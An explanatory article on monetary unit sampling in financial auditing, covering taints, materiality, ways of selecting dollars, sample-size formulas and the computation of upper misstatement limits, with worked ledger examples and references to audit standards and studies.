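# Monetary unit sampling in financial auditing, and what it offers for checking decisions by their consequence

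## What an auditor tests, and why money is the unit sampled

Monetary unit sampling (MUS), called dollar-unit sampling in older texts, is a statistical method for checking a list of recorded amounts that is too long to check in full. Financial auditors, the outside accountants who examine a company's accounts before investors and lenders rely on them, use it to choose which items to examine. Every unit of money in the list has the same chance of selection, so an $8,000 invoice is eight times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 invoice. The auditor then uses the errors found in the sample to compute an upper limit on the total error in the list.

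### The test and its terms

A company's balance sheet may show a single figure for what its customers owe, called accounts receivable. Behind that figure is a ledger with perhaps thousands of customer balances. To carry out a test of details, the auditor picks some of the balances and looks for evidence on each one from outside the ledger, usually by writing to the customer to ask what they owe. If no reply comes, the auditor can look at later payments and work out which invoices they settled. In a test of controls, the auditor instead finds out how often staff skipped a required step, such as approving a purchase. A skipped approval need not mean an error in the accounts, since the purchase may have been proper. From a test of details, the auditor has to conclude whether the total is wrong by enough money to matter.

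The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, reviewed the methods of seven large firms for its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. The FRC found that sampling is still common despite data-analysis software, and noted that checking an entire population is rarely practical.

For each item checked, the auditor ends up with two numbers. The recorded amount is the value in the books, and the audited amount is the value the auditor finds to be correct. The misstatement is the first minus the second. A positive misstatement is an overstatement and a negative one an understatement. Dividing the misstatement by the recorded amount gives the taint, which is the error per dollar recorded: a balance of $200 that should have been $150 has a misstatement of $50 and a taint of 0.25. (An item recorded at zero has no taint, because the division is impossible.)

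An auditor has to decide which discrepancies count as misstatements. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the British standard on audit sampling, gives two examples. If a customer sends a payment just before the date of the check and the company receives it just after, the customer's figure and the ledger disagree, but the ledger is not wrong. If a clerk posts a payment to the wrong customer's account, one balance is too high and another too low, but the total does not change. The auditor may reasonably leave that error out of this test, even though it could matter a good deal when assessing fraud or bad debts.

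Accountants call an error material if it is big enough to matter. In 1980 the US Financial Accounting Standards Board defined a material error as one large enough that it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report. The FRC similarly treats misstatements as material if, singly or together, they could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users.

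Materiality is set for the financial statements as a whole, so an auditor testing one account needs a separate figure for that account. This figure, the tolerable misstatement, is the largest misstatement the auditor is prepared to accept in the population tested. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, gives the example of a $1 million account with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. The auditor has to consider the other accounts when setting the figure, because errors that are immaterial individually can be material together, and some errors will go undetected.

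A misstatement can be material for reasons other than its size. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 11* notes that a smaller misstatement could influence a reasonable investor because of its circumstances, such as a conflict of interest in a deal with a related party. MUS gives a small item of that kind no extra chance of selection, so an auditor who is worried about it has to examine it separately.

Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than checking every item would. The auditor may accept an account that is materially misstated, or reject one that is not. The PCAOB treats the first mistake as a threat to the audit's effectiveness and the second mainly as a waste of effort, because the extra work that follows would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. A larger sample reduces sampling risk.

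Non-sampling risk covers every other way the auditor can reach a wrong conclusion, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The auditor may misread a document that plainly shows an error, or may choose a procedure that could never have found the error. For example, writing to every customer in the ledger will not uncover a debt that nobody entered there. The statistics of MUS deal only with sampling risk and assume that the auditor reaches the right audited amount for each item.

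### Counting errors by the item and by the dollar

*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a 1988 report by a panel of the US National Research Council, includes a small made-up account of five items, all overstated. The audited amounts and shares of dollars in this table are calculated from the panel's figures.

| Item | Recorded amount ($) | Audited amount ($) | Misstatement ($) | Taint | Share of all dollars |
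|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 2 | 800 | 760 | 40 | 0.05 | 40% |
| 3 | 600 | 540 | 60 | 0.10 | 30% |
| 4 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,720 | 280 | | 100% |

Count by the item and the account looks alarming. One item in five is completely wrong, and the average taint is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 1.00) ÷ 5, or 0.30. But the item that is completely wrong holds only 5% of the dollars, while the item with the mildest taint holds 40% of them. Weight each taint by its item's share of the dollars and the average becomes:

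0.15 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.14

Multiplying 0.14 by the total recorded amount of $2,000 gives $280, the total misstatement. Using the item-by-item average of 0.30 would have given $600, more than twice the actual misstatement.

The agreement always holds, because an item's taint times its recorded amount is, by definition, its misstatement. Adding up these products over all the items gives the total misstatement, and dividing that by the total recorded amount gives the average taint per dollar. An auditor who knows the recorded total therefore needs to learn only the average taint per dollar from the sample. The auditor can do this directly by picking dollars at random and noting the taint of the item each one belongs to.

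In real ledgers, the share of items containing errors also differs from the share of dollars those items hold. Johnson, Leitch and Neter studied 55 audits of receivables and 26 of inventory, and *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* summarises their results. In the median receivables ledger, 2.4% of items contained an error, but those items held 4.0% of the dollars. For inventory, the figures were 15.4% and 18.6%. Larger items were more likely to be wrong, but the average size of an error did not appear to grow with the item, so the taints of large items tended to be small. Many receivables ledgers also had a noticeable cluster of taints at exactly 1.00, as happens when a customer has paid in full and nobody has recorded the payment.

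These ledgers came from one large accounting firm and were in the study because they contained many errors, so ordinary ledgers probably contain fewer. Receivables tended to be overstated, while inventory errors were overstatements about as often as understatements. In a similar study at another firm, Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas found that errors in accounts payable and purchases tended to be understatements.

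### What weighting by money buys

Sampling by item also gives the right answer on average. An auditor could draw items from the five-item account with equal chances, average their misstatements in dollars and multiply by five. Over many repetitions, these estimates would also average $280, so the case for sampling dollars has to rest on some other advantage.

Precision is one possible reason to sample dollars, but it depends on how the errors are distributed. If every item in the account were overstated by 14%, any single dollar would have a taint of 0.14 and give the correct estimate of $280, whereas a single item's error, multiplied by five, could give anything from $70 to $560. With the panel's actual errors, sampling items is more precise. One item's error multiplied by five gives between $150 and $500, while one dollar gives between $100 and $2,000, because the smallest item has the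 largest misstatement. Johnson, Leitch and Neter found no clear link between the size of an item and the average size of its error, so an auditor cannot count on dollar sampling for a more precise estimate.

The better argument for sampling dollars is that it is more likely to catch large overstatements. Suppose the PCAOB's $1 million account, with its tolerable misstatement of $50,000, consists of 1,000 customer balances, and one balance of $50,000 is fictitious. An auditor who picks 60 balances without regard to size has a 6% chance of including the fictitious one. If the auditor instead picks 60 dollars at random, each has a 5% chance of belonging to the fictitious balance, and the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

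If the same $50,000 is instead divided among 50 fictitious balances of $1,000, the auditor who samples balances has roughly a 95% chance of finding at least one, much better than before. The auditor who samples dollars has the same chance as before, because 5% of the dollars are still false. Sampling by the dollar gives the same protection however the false money is divided, which matters because the auditor does not know the division in advance.

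A second advantage, which matters for the upper limit, is that a recorded dollar cannot be overstated by more than a dollar, as long as the item's true value is not below zero. Every taint is therefore at most 1, and the overstatement in the five-item account is at most $2,000. If the auditor instead counts wrong items and knows only that the largest item is $800, the worst case is five errors of $800, or $4,000, which is twice the account's recorded total.

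Auditors tend to give a simpler reason for sampling dollars, which is that it directs more of their work to the large items. The FRC gives the example of an account in which 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. An item picked at random from that account has a 20% chance of being one of the large ones, while a dollar picked at random has a 90% chance of belonging to one. The drawback is that selection depends on the recorded amounts. An item recorded at far less than its true value has a correspondingly small chance of selection, and an item missing from the books has none.

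### Where the method came from

The National Research Council panel's annotated *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* dates the first published attempt to compute sampling risk in auditing to a 1933 article. Selection in proportion to size came from survey statistics, where Hansen and Hurwitz developed it in 1943 for sampling clusters of unequal size. According to Horgan's doctoral thesis, *Monetary-unit sampling* (1994), the statistician W. Edwards Deming was the first to suggest a single dollar as the sampling unit, in 1960, but he did not take the idea further.

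The first known published work to apply the idea to accounts was van Heerden's *Steekproeven als middel van accountantscontrole* ("Sampling as a means of auditing", 1961), which took the Dutch guilder as the sampling unit. Van Heerden treated each guilder as either wholly right or wholly wrong, and counted the wrong ones as the last in the item. A balance of 200 that should be 150 therefore consists of 150 right guilders followed by 50 wrong ones. The later convention, which uses taints, treats each of the 200 as wrong by a quarter. Both methods give the same average error per unit of money. American accountants were slow to hear of van Heerden's work.

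In the United States, the impetus came from a problem that Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, found after he began studying statistical sampling for the firm's audits in the late 1950s. The usual formulas broke down when few or no items were wrong. Clean samples, those with no errors, are common. Horgan puts the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 60 items at 55% when 1% of all the items are wrong. Stringer thought that all clean samples of the same size should lead the auditor to the same conclusion, but with the usual estimates of an account's total they did not. He and Frederick Stephan of Princeton University devised a procedure that met this requirement, and Stringer presented it to the American Statistical Association in 1963.

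Accounts differ on whether that procedure already sampled money. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes it as apparently the original implementation of dollar-unit sampling. Horgan writes that in 1963 Stringer still took a stratified sample of whole items, and that the new part was how Stringer evaluated the errors. Haskins & Sells eventually did select by money, calling the technique cumulative monetary amounts sampling, and described it in its 1970 manual. On this evidence, van Heerden has the stronger claim to introducing money as the sampling unit, and Stringer to the formula for the upper limit that still bears Stringer's name.

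Rod Anderson and Albert Teitlebaum published "Dollar-unit Sampling" in the magazine *Canadian Chartered Accountant* in April 1973. They gave the first complete description of how to select individual dollars from a running total of the recorded amounts, and proposed using Stringer's formula to evaluate the sample.

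## Drawing the sample

To draw a monetary unit sample, an auditor needs a list of recorded amounts, a sampling interval and at least one random number. The sampling interval is the total recorded amount divided by the number of selections, so a $25,000 ledger with five selections has an interval of $5,000. The auditor picks one dollar from each interval and examines the whole item that dollar belongs to. According to *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, some auditors picture the dollar as a hook that pulls up the rest of the balance.

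### Taking every 5,000th dollar

In systematic selection, also called fixed-interval selection, the auditor randomly chooses one dollar from the first interval, called the random start, and then selects further dollars one interval apart. In the made-up ledger below, the interval is $5,000 and the random start is 2,000, so the auditor selects the 2,000th, 7,000th, 12,000th, 17,000th and 22,000th dollars.

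| Balance | Recorded amount ($) | Running total ($) | Selected dollars in the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | |
| 2 | 1,600 | 2,500 | 2,000th |
| 3 | 300 | 2,800 | |
| 4 | 2,400 | 5,200 | |
| 5 | 700 | 5,900 | |
| 6 | 8,500 | 14,400 | 7,000th and 12,000th |
| 7 | 1,200 | 15,600 | |
| 8 | 3,100 | 18,700 | 17,000th |
| 9 | 400 | 19,100 | |
| 10 | 5,900 | 25,000 | 22,000th |

Balance 2 runs from the 901st dollar to the 2,500th, so it contains the 2,000th. The auditor examines balances 2, 6, 8 and 10.

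The AICPA gives a version of this method for an adding machine that doesn't require numbering the dollars. The auditor enters the random start as a negative number (here −2,000) and adds the recorded amounts one at a time. Whenever the running total reaches zero or more, the latest balance contains a selected dollar. Balance 1 brings the total to −1,100 and balance 2 brings it to 500, so the auditor sets balance 2 aside for examination and subtracts the interval, which leaves −4,500. After balance 6 the total is 7,400, and the auditor has to subtract the interval twice to get below zero, once for each selected dollar in that balance.

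The same arithmetic provides a check on the list. At the end of this ledger the machine shows −2,000. Adding back the random start of 2,000 and the five intervals subtracted along the way gives 25,000, which should agree with a control total, meaning the account's total from the company's own records. If it does not, the auditor has skipped a balance, entered one wrongly, or received a list that does not match the accounts. (The comparison covers positive amounts only, because auditors take negative balances out beforehand and test them separately.)

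Every dollar has an equal chance of selection only if the starting point is random, and software does not always randomize it. In jfa, an R package for audit sampling, fixed-interval selection takes the first dollar of every interval by default, according to the package's *Selecting statistical audit samples*. An auditor who keeps this default will get the same items each time, and anyone else with the list and the interval could predict which ones.

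### Large balances and repeat selections

The selected dollars are 5,000 apart, so any 5,000 consecutive dollars contain exactly one of them. A balance of $5,000 or more therefore always enters the sample. For a smaller balance, the chance of selection is its recorded amount divided by the $5,000 interval, which is 62% for balance 8 and 6% for balance 3.

Balance 6 always contains at least one selected dollar, and for 70% of the possible starts it contains two. The AICPA tells auditors to ignore the repeat and count the balance once when they evaluate the sample. When balance 6 contains two, they examine four items instead of the planned five, but examining it a second time would reveal nothing new.

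Some auditors examine large balances separately before they sample the rest. *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods* (Horgan, 1998) quotes a Canadian software manual that describes this practice, in which the auditor adds the errors in the large balances to the estimate for the rest. Taking balances 6 and 10 out of the made-up ledger leaves $10,600. The $5,000 interval then gives two or three selections, depending on the start, because the remaining total is not an exact multiple of the interval.

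### Random and cell selection

In random selection, the auditor draws a separate random number between 1 and 25,000 for each selection instead of spacing the selections evenly. Cell selection is a compromise. The auditor keeps the five intervals (the cells) but draws a separate random dollar within each. Here are the chances of examining four of the balances in the made-up ledger when each method makes five selections.

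| Balance | Recorded amount ($) | Fixed interval | Cell | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 8 | 3,100 | 62% | 62% | 48% |
| 10 | 5,900 | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| 6 | 8,500 | 100% | 98% | 87% |

Random selection misses the largest balance in the ledger about one time in eight, because all five draws can fall elsewhere. Cell selection does better, but it guarantees selection only for balances that fill a whole cell. Balance 10 fills the last cell, from the 20,001st dollar to the 25,000th. Balance 6 is larger, but it lies across two cells without filling either, so both draws miss it about 2% of the time. Only a balance of about twice the interval or more is sure to fill a cell wherever it falls. These differences matter little to an auditor who has already taken out the large balances.

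Repeat selections are a bigger problem. Random selection can pick the same balance several times, and cell selection can pick a balance twice if it lies across a cell boundary. Horgan measured the effect by drawing thousands of simulated samples from two real lists of customer debts, one with 3,711 mostly small balances and the other with 586 larger ones. With a target of 100 from the shorter list, random selection produced 81 different balances on average and never more than 90, while cell selection averaged 96. Fixed-interval selection produced the full 100 every time because Horgan had removed any balance larger than the interval.

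In most of Horgan's comparisons, the upper limit on misstatement also varied least from sample to sample under fixed-interval selection. In the most favourable case, with 100 selections from the shorter list, the variance of the limit was 26% of what it was under random selection. Horgan goes too far in concluding that 26 fixed-interval selections would be as precise as 100 random ones, because fixed intervals gave no gain with 30 selections from the same list and the same errors. The advantage came from the larger sample, because at 100 selections the interval was about £36,213, almost exactly the size of the largest balance, so the biggest balances entered nearly every sample.

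Some methods need no running total. In sieve selection, for each item, the auditor draws a random number between 1 and the sampling interval and examines the item if its recorded amount is at least that number. Large items are still certain to enter the sample and no item can enter twice, but the sample size varies by chance. When Horgan drew sieve samples from the shorter list with a target of 100 items, their sizes ranged from 78 to 129. A modified version, available in jfa, fixes the sample size. The program divides each recorded amount by a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the items with the largest results, up to the number the auditor wants.

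### Whether the order of the list matters

Fixed-interval selection can produce a misleading sample if errors recur at the same spacing as the selections. Suppose a landlord's ledger contains 500 rents of $1,000 each, listed building by building, with five flats to a building. The rent for the top flat in every building is $150 too high, so the $500,000 ledger is overstated by $15,000. An interval of $5,000 covers exactly one building, so the auditor examines the same floor of every building. There is a 20% chance that this is the top floor and all 100 selections are errors, and an 80% chance that the sample contains no errors. With 100 random draws, the chance of missing every top flat would have been about two in ten billion.

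Few real ledgers are this regular, and balances of different sizes would soon break up the pattern. But even in an irregular ledger, a single random number determines the whole sample. The usual calculations of sampling risk assume instead that the draws are independent of one another. The ten-balance ledger has 5,000 possible starts, but they lead to only nine different sets of balances, and balances 1 and 2 can never appear in the same sample.

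Hoogduin, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Does Systematic Selection Lead to Unreliable Risk Assessments in Monetary-Unit Sampling Applications?*, tested whether this makes the risk figures unreliable. They compared systematic selection with the known statistical behaviour of simple random samples and found that the risk assessments were materially wrong often enough to be a concern. The problem worsened as the interval narrowed, taints grew, and errors became more concentrated in the larger items. Since other methods are available, they advised auditors not to use systematic selection at all.

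Horgan's simulations seem to contradict the warning from Hoogduin and colleagues. The upper limits from fixed-interval samples were as reliable as those from any other method, and on average they met or exceeded their nominal 95% confidence level. But Horgan averaged the results over many patterns of error, so one bad arrangement would hardly have shown up. The errors also came from statistical models, so there was no particular reason for them to line up with the interval. The warning deserves more weight because an auditor has one ledger in one order, and good average reliability over many ledgers helps little if that order is a bad one.

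Shuffling the list first is an easy remedy, and jfa has an option for it. *Statistical Audit Sampling with R* (Derks, 2023, chapter *Selection*) treats fixed-interval selection as equivalent to random selection when the errors fall in random order. Large balances are certain to enter the sample whatever the order. But if the ledger was sorted by branch, for example, shuffling removes the guarantee that evenly spaced selections give every large branch its share. Cell selection keeps most of the even spread and largely avoids the problem of repeating patterns, so it suits an auditor who wants to leave the list as it is.

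### How many dollars to select

The number of selections depends on how sure the auditor wants to be of detecting a material overstatement. For example, an account is recorded at $500,000, with a tolerable misstatement of $15,000, or 3%. The auditor expects no errors and will accept the account if the sample contains none. The auditor is willing to run a 5% risk of accepting the account when it is overstated by $15,000.

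Suppose that 3% of the dollars are completely false. One random draw misses them with probability 0.97, and *n* independent draws all miss them with probability 0.97^*n*. The auditor wants this to be no more than 0.05. For a small proportion *p*, the chance of missing every time, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is very close to e^(−*np*), where e is about 2.718. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives:

*np* = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, or about 3.00

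This gives the confidence factor of 3.00, the average number of false dollars a sample must contain for the chance of containing none to fall to 5%. The approximation is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of rare events. When *p* is 0.03, the auditor needs 3.00 ÷ 0.03 = 100 selections, so the interval is $500,000 ÷ 100 = $5,000.

There is a shorter way to get to the interval. Since *p* is the tolerable misstatement divided by the recorded total, the total cancels out:

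Sampling interval = tolerable misstatement ÷ confidence factor = $15,000 ÷ 3.00 = $5,000

A $1 million account with the same tolerable misstatement would have the same interval and need 200 selections. Because the interval does not depend on the total, the auditor can start selecting before the list is complete, for instance by sampling the first nine months of sales before the year ends. The AICPA lists this as an advantage of the method. Another advantage is that the auditor does not have to guess beforehand how much the audited amounts vary, as the classical methods for estimating a total require.

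An auditor who has good evidence from other tests may accept a higher risk. The AICPA's confidence factors for clean samples are 2 for a risk of about 14% and 1 for a risk of about 37%. In this account a factor of 2 would widen the interval to $7,500 and cut the sample to 67.

The calculation assumes that the false dollars are completely false because that is the hardest case to detect. If the same $15,000 came from items overstated by half, those items would hold 6% of the dollars, and the chance that 100 draws missed all of them would be 0.94^100, or about 0.2%. If the auditor does find errors, the confidence factor for clean samples is no longer enough, and the auditor also needs a way to turn taints into an upper limit.

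These formulas don't use the number of items in the account. A $500,000 account needs 100 selections whether it consists of 2,000 balances or 200,000, because in both cases the auditor is sampling from 500,000 dollars. Population size matters only when the sample is a noticeable part of the population. In the chapter *Planning*, Derks works out the 3% example in three ways. The Poisson approximation gives 100 selections, the exact formula for independent draws gives 99, and drawing without repeats from a population of only 1,000 units gives 94.

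### Allowing for some errors

In this example, a single wrong dollar in a sample of 100 pushes the upper limit above the tolerable misstatement, so 100 is a poor sample size if the auditor expects a few mistakes. Suppose the account contains $3,000 of completely false dollars, far below the tolerable $15,000. The chance that 100 random draws include at least one of them is 1 − 0.994^100, or about 45%. If they do, the auditor can't accept the account without doing more work, even though its misstatement is tolerable.

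The AICPA's approximate solution is to reserve part of the tolerable misstatement for the expected errors. The auditor multiplies the expected misstatement by an expansion factor, which is 1.6 for a 5% risk, and subtracts the result before dividing by the confidence factor:

$3,000 × 1.6 = $4,800

$15,000 − $4,800 = $10,200

$10,200 ÷ 3.00 = $3,400

With an interval of $3,400, the account needs 147 selections instead of 100. The expansion factor is greater than 1 because an error in the sample raises the best estimate of total misstatement and also makes that estimate less certain. The upper limit therefore rises by more than the projected misstatement.

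Auditors can also look up the sample size in a table, which may give a very different answer. At a 5% risk and a 3% tolerable rate, the AICPA's table gives 157 selections for an expected rate of 0.5%. The $3,000 of expected misstatement in this example is 0.6% of the account, which is not in the table, so the auditor has to move up to the next rate shown and take 208 selections instead of 147.

The jump comes from counting whole errors. Derks's exact calculations show that 157 selections are enough to tolerate one completely wrong unit and 208 are enough to tolerate two. The formula with the expansion factor allows for fractions of an error. Each dollar in the sample of 147 represents $3,400, so an allowance of $3,000 covers slightly less than one completely false dollar. An auditor who expects many small taints can reasonably use the smaller sample. If the likely errors are fictitious or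 already-paid balances, which have taints of 1, a sample of 147 is too small to tolerate even one.

If the auditor begins with a smaller sample and adds to it when an error turns up, a materially misstated account has two chances to pass. jfa's *Planning statistical audit samples* describes a plan in which the auditor accepts the account if the first sample is clean, and draws a second sample of equal size if the first contains exactly one error. Keeping the overall risk of accepting a materially misstated account below 5% takes 103 selections at each stage. Such an account has a 4.3% chance of passing the first stage. It has a 13.8% chance of producing exactly one error there, and then a 4.3% chance of passing the second stage, which brings the total risk to about 4.9%. If the second stage is needed, the auditor makes 206 selections in all, compared with 157 for a plan that allowed for one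 error from the start.

### Splitting up a false amount

If the auditor draws dollars independently, a dishonest manager gains nothing by splitting a false amount into smaller ones. When 3% of the total value is completely false, the probability that 100 draws all miss the false dollars is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%, whether those dollars are in one balance or many.

Under fixed-interval selection, splitting does help the manager a little. A single false balance of $15,000 is three times the $5,000 interval, so it always enters the sample. The table below shows what happens when the manager divides it up and the interval stays the same. The table assumes each false item is selected independently, which is exactly true of sieve selection and roughly true of fixed-interval selection from a shuffled list.

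| False items | Chance of selecting each one | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of $15,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 of $5,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 of $3,000 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 15 of $1,000 | 20% | 3.5% |
| 150 of $100 | 2% | 4.8% |
| 15,000 of $1 | 0.02% | 5.0% |

The chance of escaping detection never rises above 5%, the risk the auditor already accepted, no matter how finely the manager splits the amount. Inventing 15,000 customers who owe a dollar each would also take a lot of work and would probably attract attention for other reasons.

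If the list is not shuffled, the figures depend on where the false items are. Fifteen fictitious balances of $1,000 next to one another form a run of $15,000, and three of the selected dollars will fall in it. If each balance begins exactly $5,000 after the one before, as with the top-floor rents, the sample misses all fifteen 80% of the time. A manager who controls the order of the ledger and can guess the interval could arrange this on purpose, which is another reason to shuffle.

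Splitting a false amount into many balances hides it more effectively when the total is smaller. A single false balance of $5,000 always enters the sample, but the sample misses all of 50 false balances of $100 about 36% of the time. However, the auditor chose the interval to catch false balances totaling $15,000, and a false $5,000 on its own is well within the tolerable misstatement.

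## Computing an upper limit on misstatement

After checking the sample, the auditor has a taint for each selected dollar, usually zero, and uses these taints to compute two figures for the whole account. The projected misstatement is the best estimate of the total misstatement. The upper misstatement limit is higher because it allows for errors the sample may have missed. If the limit is no more than the tolerable misstatement, the auditor can accept the account.

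### Why textbook intervals fail

Suppose the earlier $500,000 account, with its tolerable misstatement of $15,000, consists of 2,000 customer balances. The textbook approach, which auditors call the difference method, is to draw a random sample of balances, average their misstatements and multiply by 2,000 to estimate the total misstatement. The sample also yields a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of large samples usually follow.

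Suppose the auditor checks 100 of 2,000 balances and finds a single error of $200. The average misstatement is $2, so the estimated total is $4,000. When a sample contains only one error, the standard error equals the estimate, so the upper end of the interval is about $4,000 + 1.96 × $4,000 = $11,840. If that one error had been $10, the upper end would have been about $592. With no errors at all, the estimate, the standard error and the upper end are all zero, so the auditor would be claiming that the 1,900 unexamined balances contain no net error.

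The AICPA says that conclusion is wrong, because some sampling risk remains unless the auditor examines every item. It mentions a suggestion that auditors rely on the difference method only when the sample contains at least 20 to 50 errors.

Few samples of receivables would contain that many. Johnson, Leitch and Neter found a median error rate of 2.4% of items in receivables. At that rate, a sample of 100 balances contains two or three errors on average and has a 9% chance of containing none. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports that a quarter of the receivables ledgers had an error rate of 0.4% or less. At 0.4%, two in three samples of 100 would contain no errors. Errors were much more common in inventory, where the median rate was 15.4% and a quarter of the ledgers had rates of 39.9% or above. Even so, a sample of 100 at the median rate would contain only about 15 errors.

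Those audits, chosen for their many errors, date from before 1981. *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling* (Durney, Elder and Glover, 2014) examined 160 uses of sampling at a large firm after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for US company accounts and created the PCAOB. Errors were rarer and smaller than in the earlier research, which makes the difference method even less suitable for these accounts.

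The true rates may be somewhat higher than any of these figures. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* points out that studies of this kind have relied mainly on errors that auditors detected and recorded in their working papers. Errors the auditors missed are not in the data.

In work published in 1987, Frost and Tamura measured how badly the difference method performs when errors are rare. They simulated accounts containing only overstatements, most of them small and a few large. The true misstatement should lie above a 95% interval 2.5% of the time and below it 2.5% of the time. With samples of 100 items and an error rate of 1%, it was above the interval 48.5% of the time and almost never below it. Most of these failures came from samples with no errors, which make up 37% of samples at that size and error rate. For those samples the method gives an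 upper limit of zero, which is too low because the account does contain overstatements.

The failure rate falls only slowly as the sample grows. In Frost and Tamura's results, it depended mostly on the expected number of errors in the sample. With two expected errors, the true misstatement exceeded the upper end about a third of the time, whether the sample was 200 items at a 1% error rate or 50 items at 4%. With 16 expected errors, the failure rate was still about 10%. With 128 expected errors, from 800 items at a 16% error rate, it was 4.5% instead of the intended 2.5%.

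Neter and Loebbecke had already found the same weakness in 1975, using populations built from real audit data. They varied the error rate in four sets of company records and drew 600 samples at each rate. *Statistical Methods in Auditing* (Swinamer, 1996) reproduces their results. The table shows how often the interval contained the true total for one manufacturer's receivables, where all the errors were overstatements. Each sample had 100 selections, and the interval was supposed to contain the true total 95.4% of the time.

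| Method | 0.5% of items wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference method | 23.3% | 73.7% | 80.3% | 90.8% |
| Mean per unit | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Mean per unit, in 20 size groups | 96.7% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 94.8% |
| Average taint per dollar | 5.2% | 31.5% | 44.8% | 77.0% |

In the mean-per-unit method, the auditor averages the audited amounts of the sampled items and multiplies by the number of items in the account. The calculation doesn't use the sampled items' recorded amounts. It works even if the sample contains no errors, but balances vary so much in size that the standard error was 36% of the account's total. Sorting the balances into 20 groups by size and sampling each group separately cut the standard error to about 1% of the total and made the confidence intervals reliable. But for another manufacturer's receivables, the intervals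 contained the true total only 89.2% of the time when 10% of the items were wrong.

Even after grouping items by size, auditors can still reach different conclusions from different error-free samples, which is the problem that troubled Stringer. With a standard error of 0.9%, an auditor could easily estimate a misstatement of $4,500 in a $500,000 account from a sample with no errors.

The last row of the table matters most for MUS because Neter and Loebbecke drew those samples by the dollar. The intervals they computed from the normal distribution performed worse than the difference method at every error rate shown. Sampling by the dollar therefore does not solve the problem of rare errors unless the auditor also computes the limit differently.

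Anderson and Teitlebaum explained the underlying mistake in their 1973 article, in a passage that Swinamer quotes. An auditor who treats the spread of two or three small errors as typical of the account assumes that the account contains no large errors, when the auditor is supposed to be finding out whether it does.

### A sample with no errors

The solution is to work from the number of errors instead of their spread. For any given share of wrong dollars in the account, the auditor can calculate the chance of drawing a clean sample. The upper limit on that share is the value at which the chance falls to 5%. For 100 independent draws, the auditor solves (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05:

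*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

A clean sample of 100 therefore puts an upper limit of 2.95% on the share of wrong dollars. No dollar can be overstated by more than a dollar, so the limit on total misstatement is 0.0295 × $500,000, or about $14,750.

In practice, auditors usually use the Poisson approximation, which gives the confidence factor of 3.00 for a clean sample:

Upper misstatement limit = confidence factor × sampling interval = 3.00 × $5,000 = $15,000

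The approximation gives a slightly higher limit than the exact formula, but it lets auditors use the same table of factors for every sample size. The AICPA calls the $15,000 "basic precision", and it is the lowest limit this sample can produce. It equals the tolerable misstatement because the auditor set the sampling interval by dividing the tolerable misstatement by 3.00. An auditor who planned the sample this way and finds no errors can therefore accept the account without further calculation.

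The 5% risk describes the method rather than any particular account. Gill (1983), in *The sieve method as an alternative to dollar-unit sampling*, explains it as a rule of behaviour. The misstatement is fixed but unknown, while the limit depends on which errors enter the sample. An auditor who always states that the misstatement is below the computed limit has at most a 5% risk of drawing a sample that makes the statement false, whatever the misstatement really is. The chance that a particular account with a clean sample is materially misstated is a different figure, because it also depends on how likely a material misstatement was before sampling. It should be lower at a well-run company than at a badly run one.

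The calculation also assumes independent draws, which fixed-interval selection does not provide. Cell and sieve selection are not equivalent to independent draws from the whole account either, but Gill shows that with these methods the real risk is no higher than the stated risk at the levels auditors use. Both spread the selections more evenly than independent draws would, so an error is, if anything, harder to miss.

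### Completely false items

When the sample contains errors, the auditor calculates the average number of false dollars per sample, λ, at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding so few. The Poisson chance of finding no more than one is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a λ of 4.744, which the AICPA rounds up to 4.75. The other factors in this table come from the same kind of calculation. The dollar amounts are for an interval of $5,000 and assume that each error is a completely false item smaller than the interval.

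| Errors found | Confidence factor at 5% risk | Increase in factor | Projected misstatement ($) | Upper misstatement limit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | | 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 5,000 | 23,750 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1.55 | 10,000 | 31,500 |
| 3 | 7.76 | 1.46 | 15,000 | 38,800 |
| 4 | 9.16 | 1.40 | 20,000 | 45,800 |
| 5 | 10.52 | 1.36 | 25,000 | 52,600 |

Each completely false item adds one whole interval, $5,000, to the projected misstatement, however small it is. The AICPA gives the example of two customer balances, recorded at $10 and $20, that should both be zero. The auditor finds $30 of misstatement but projects $10,000 and computes an upper limit of $31,500.

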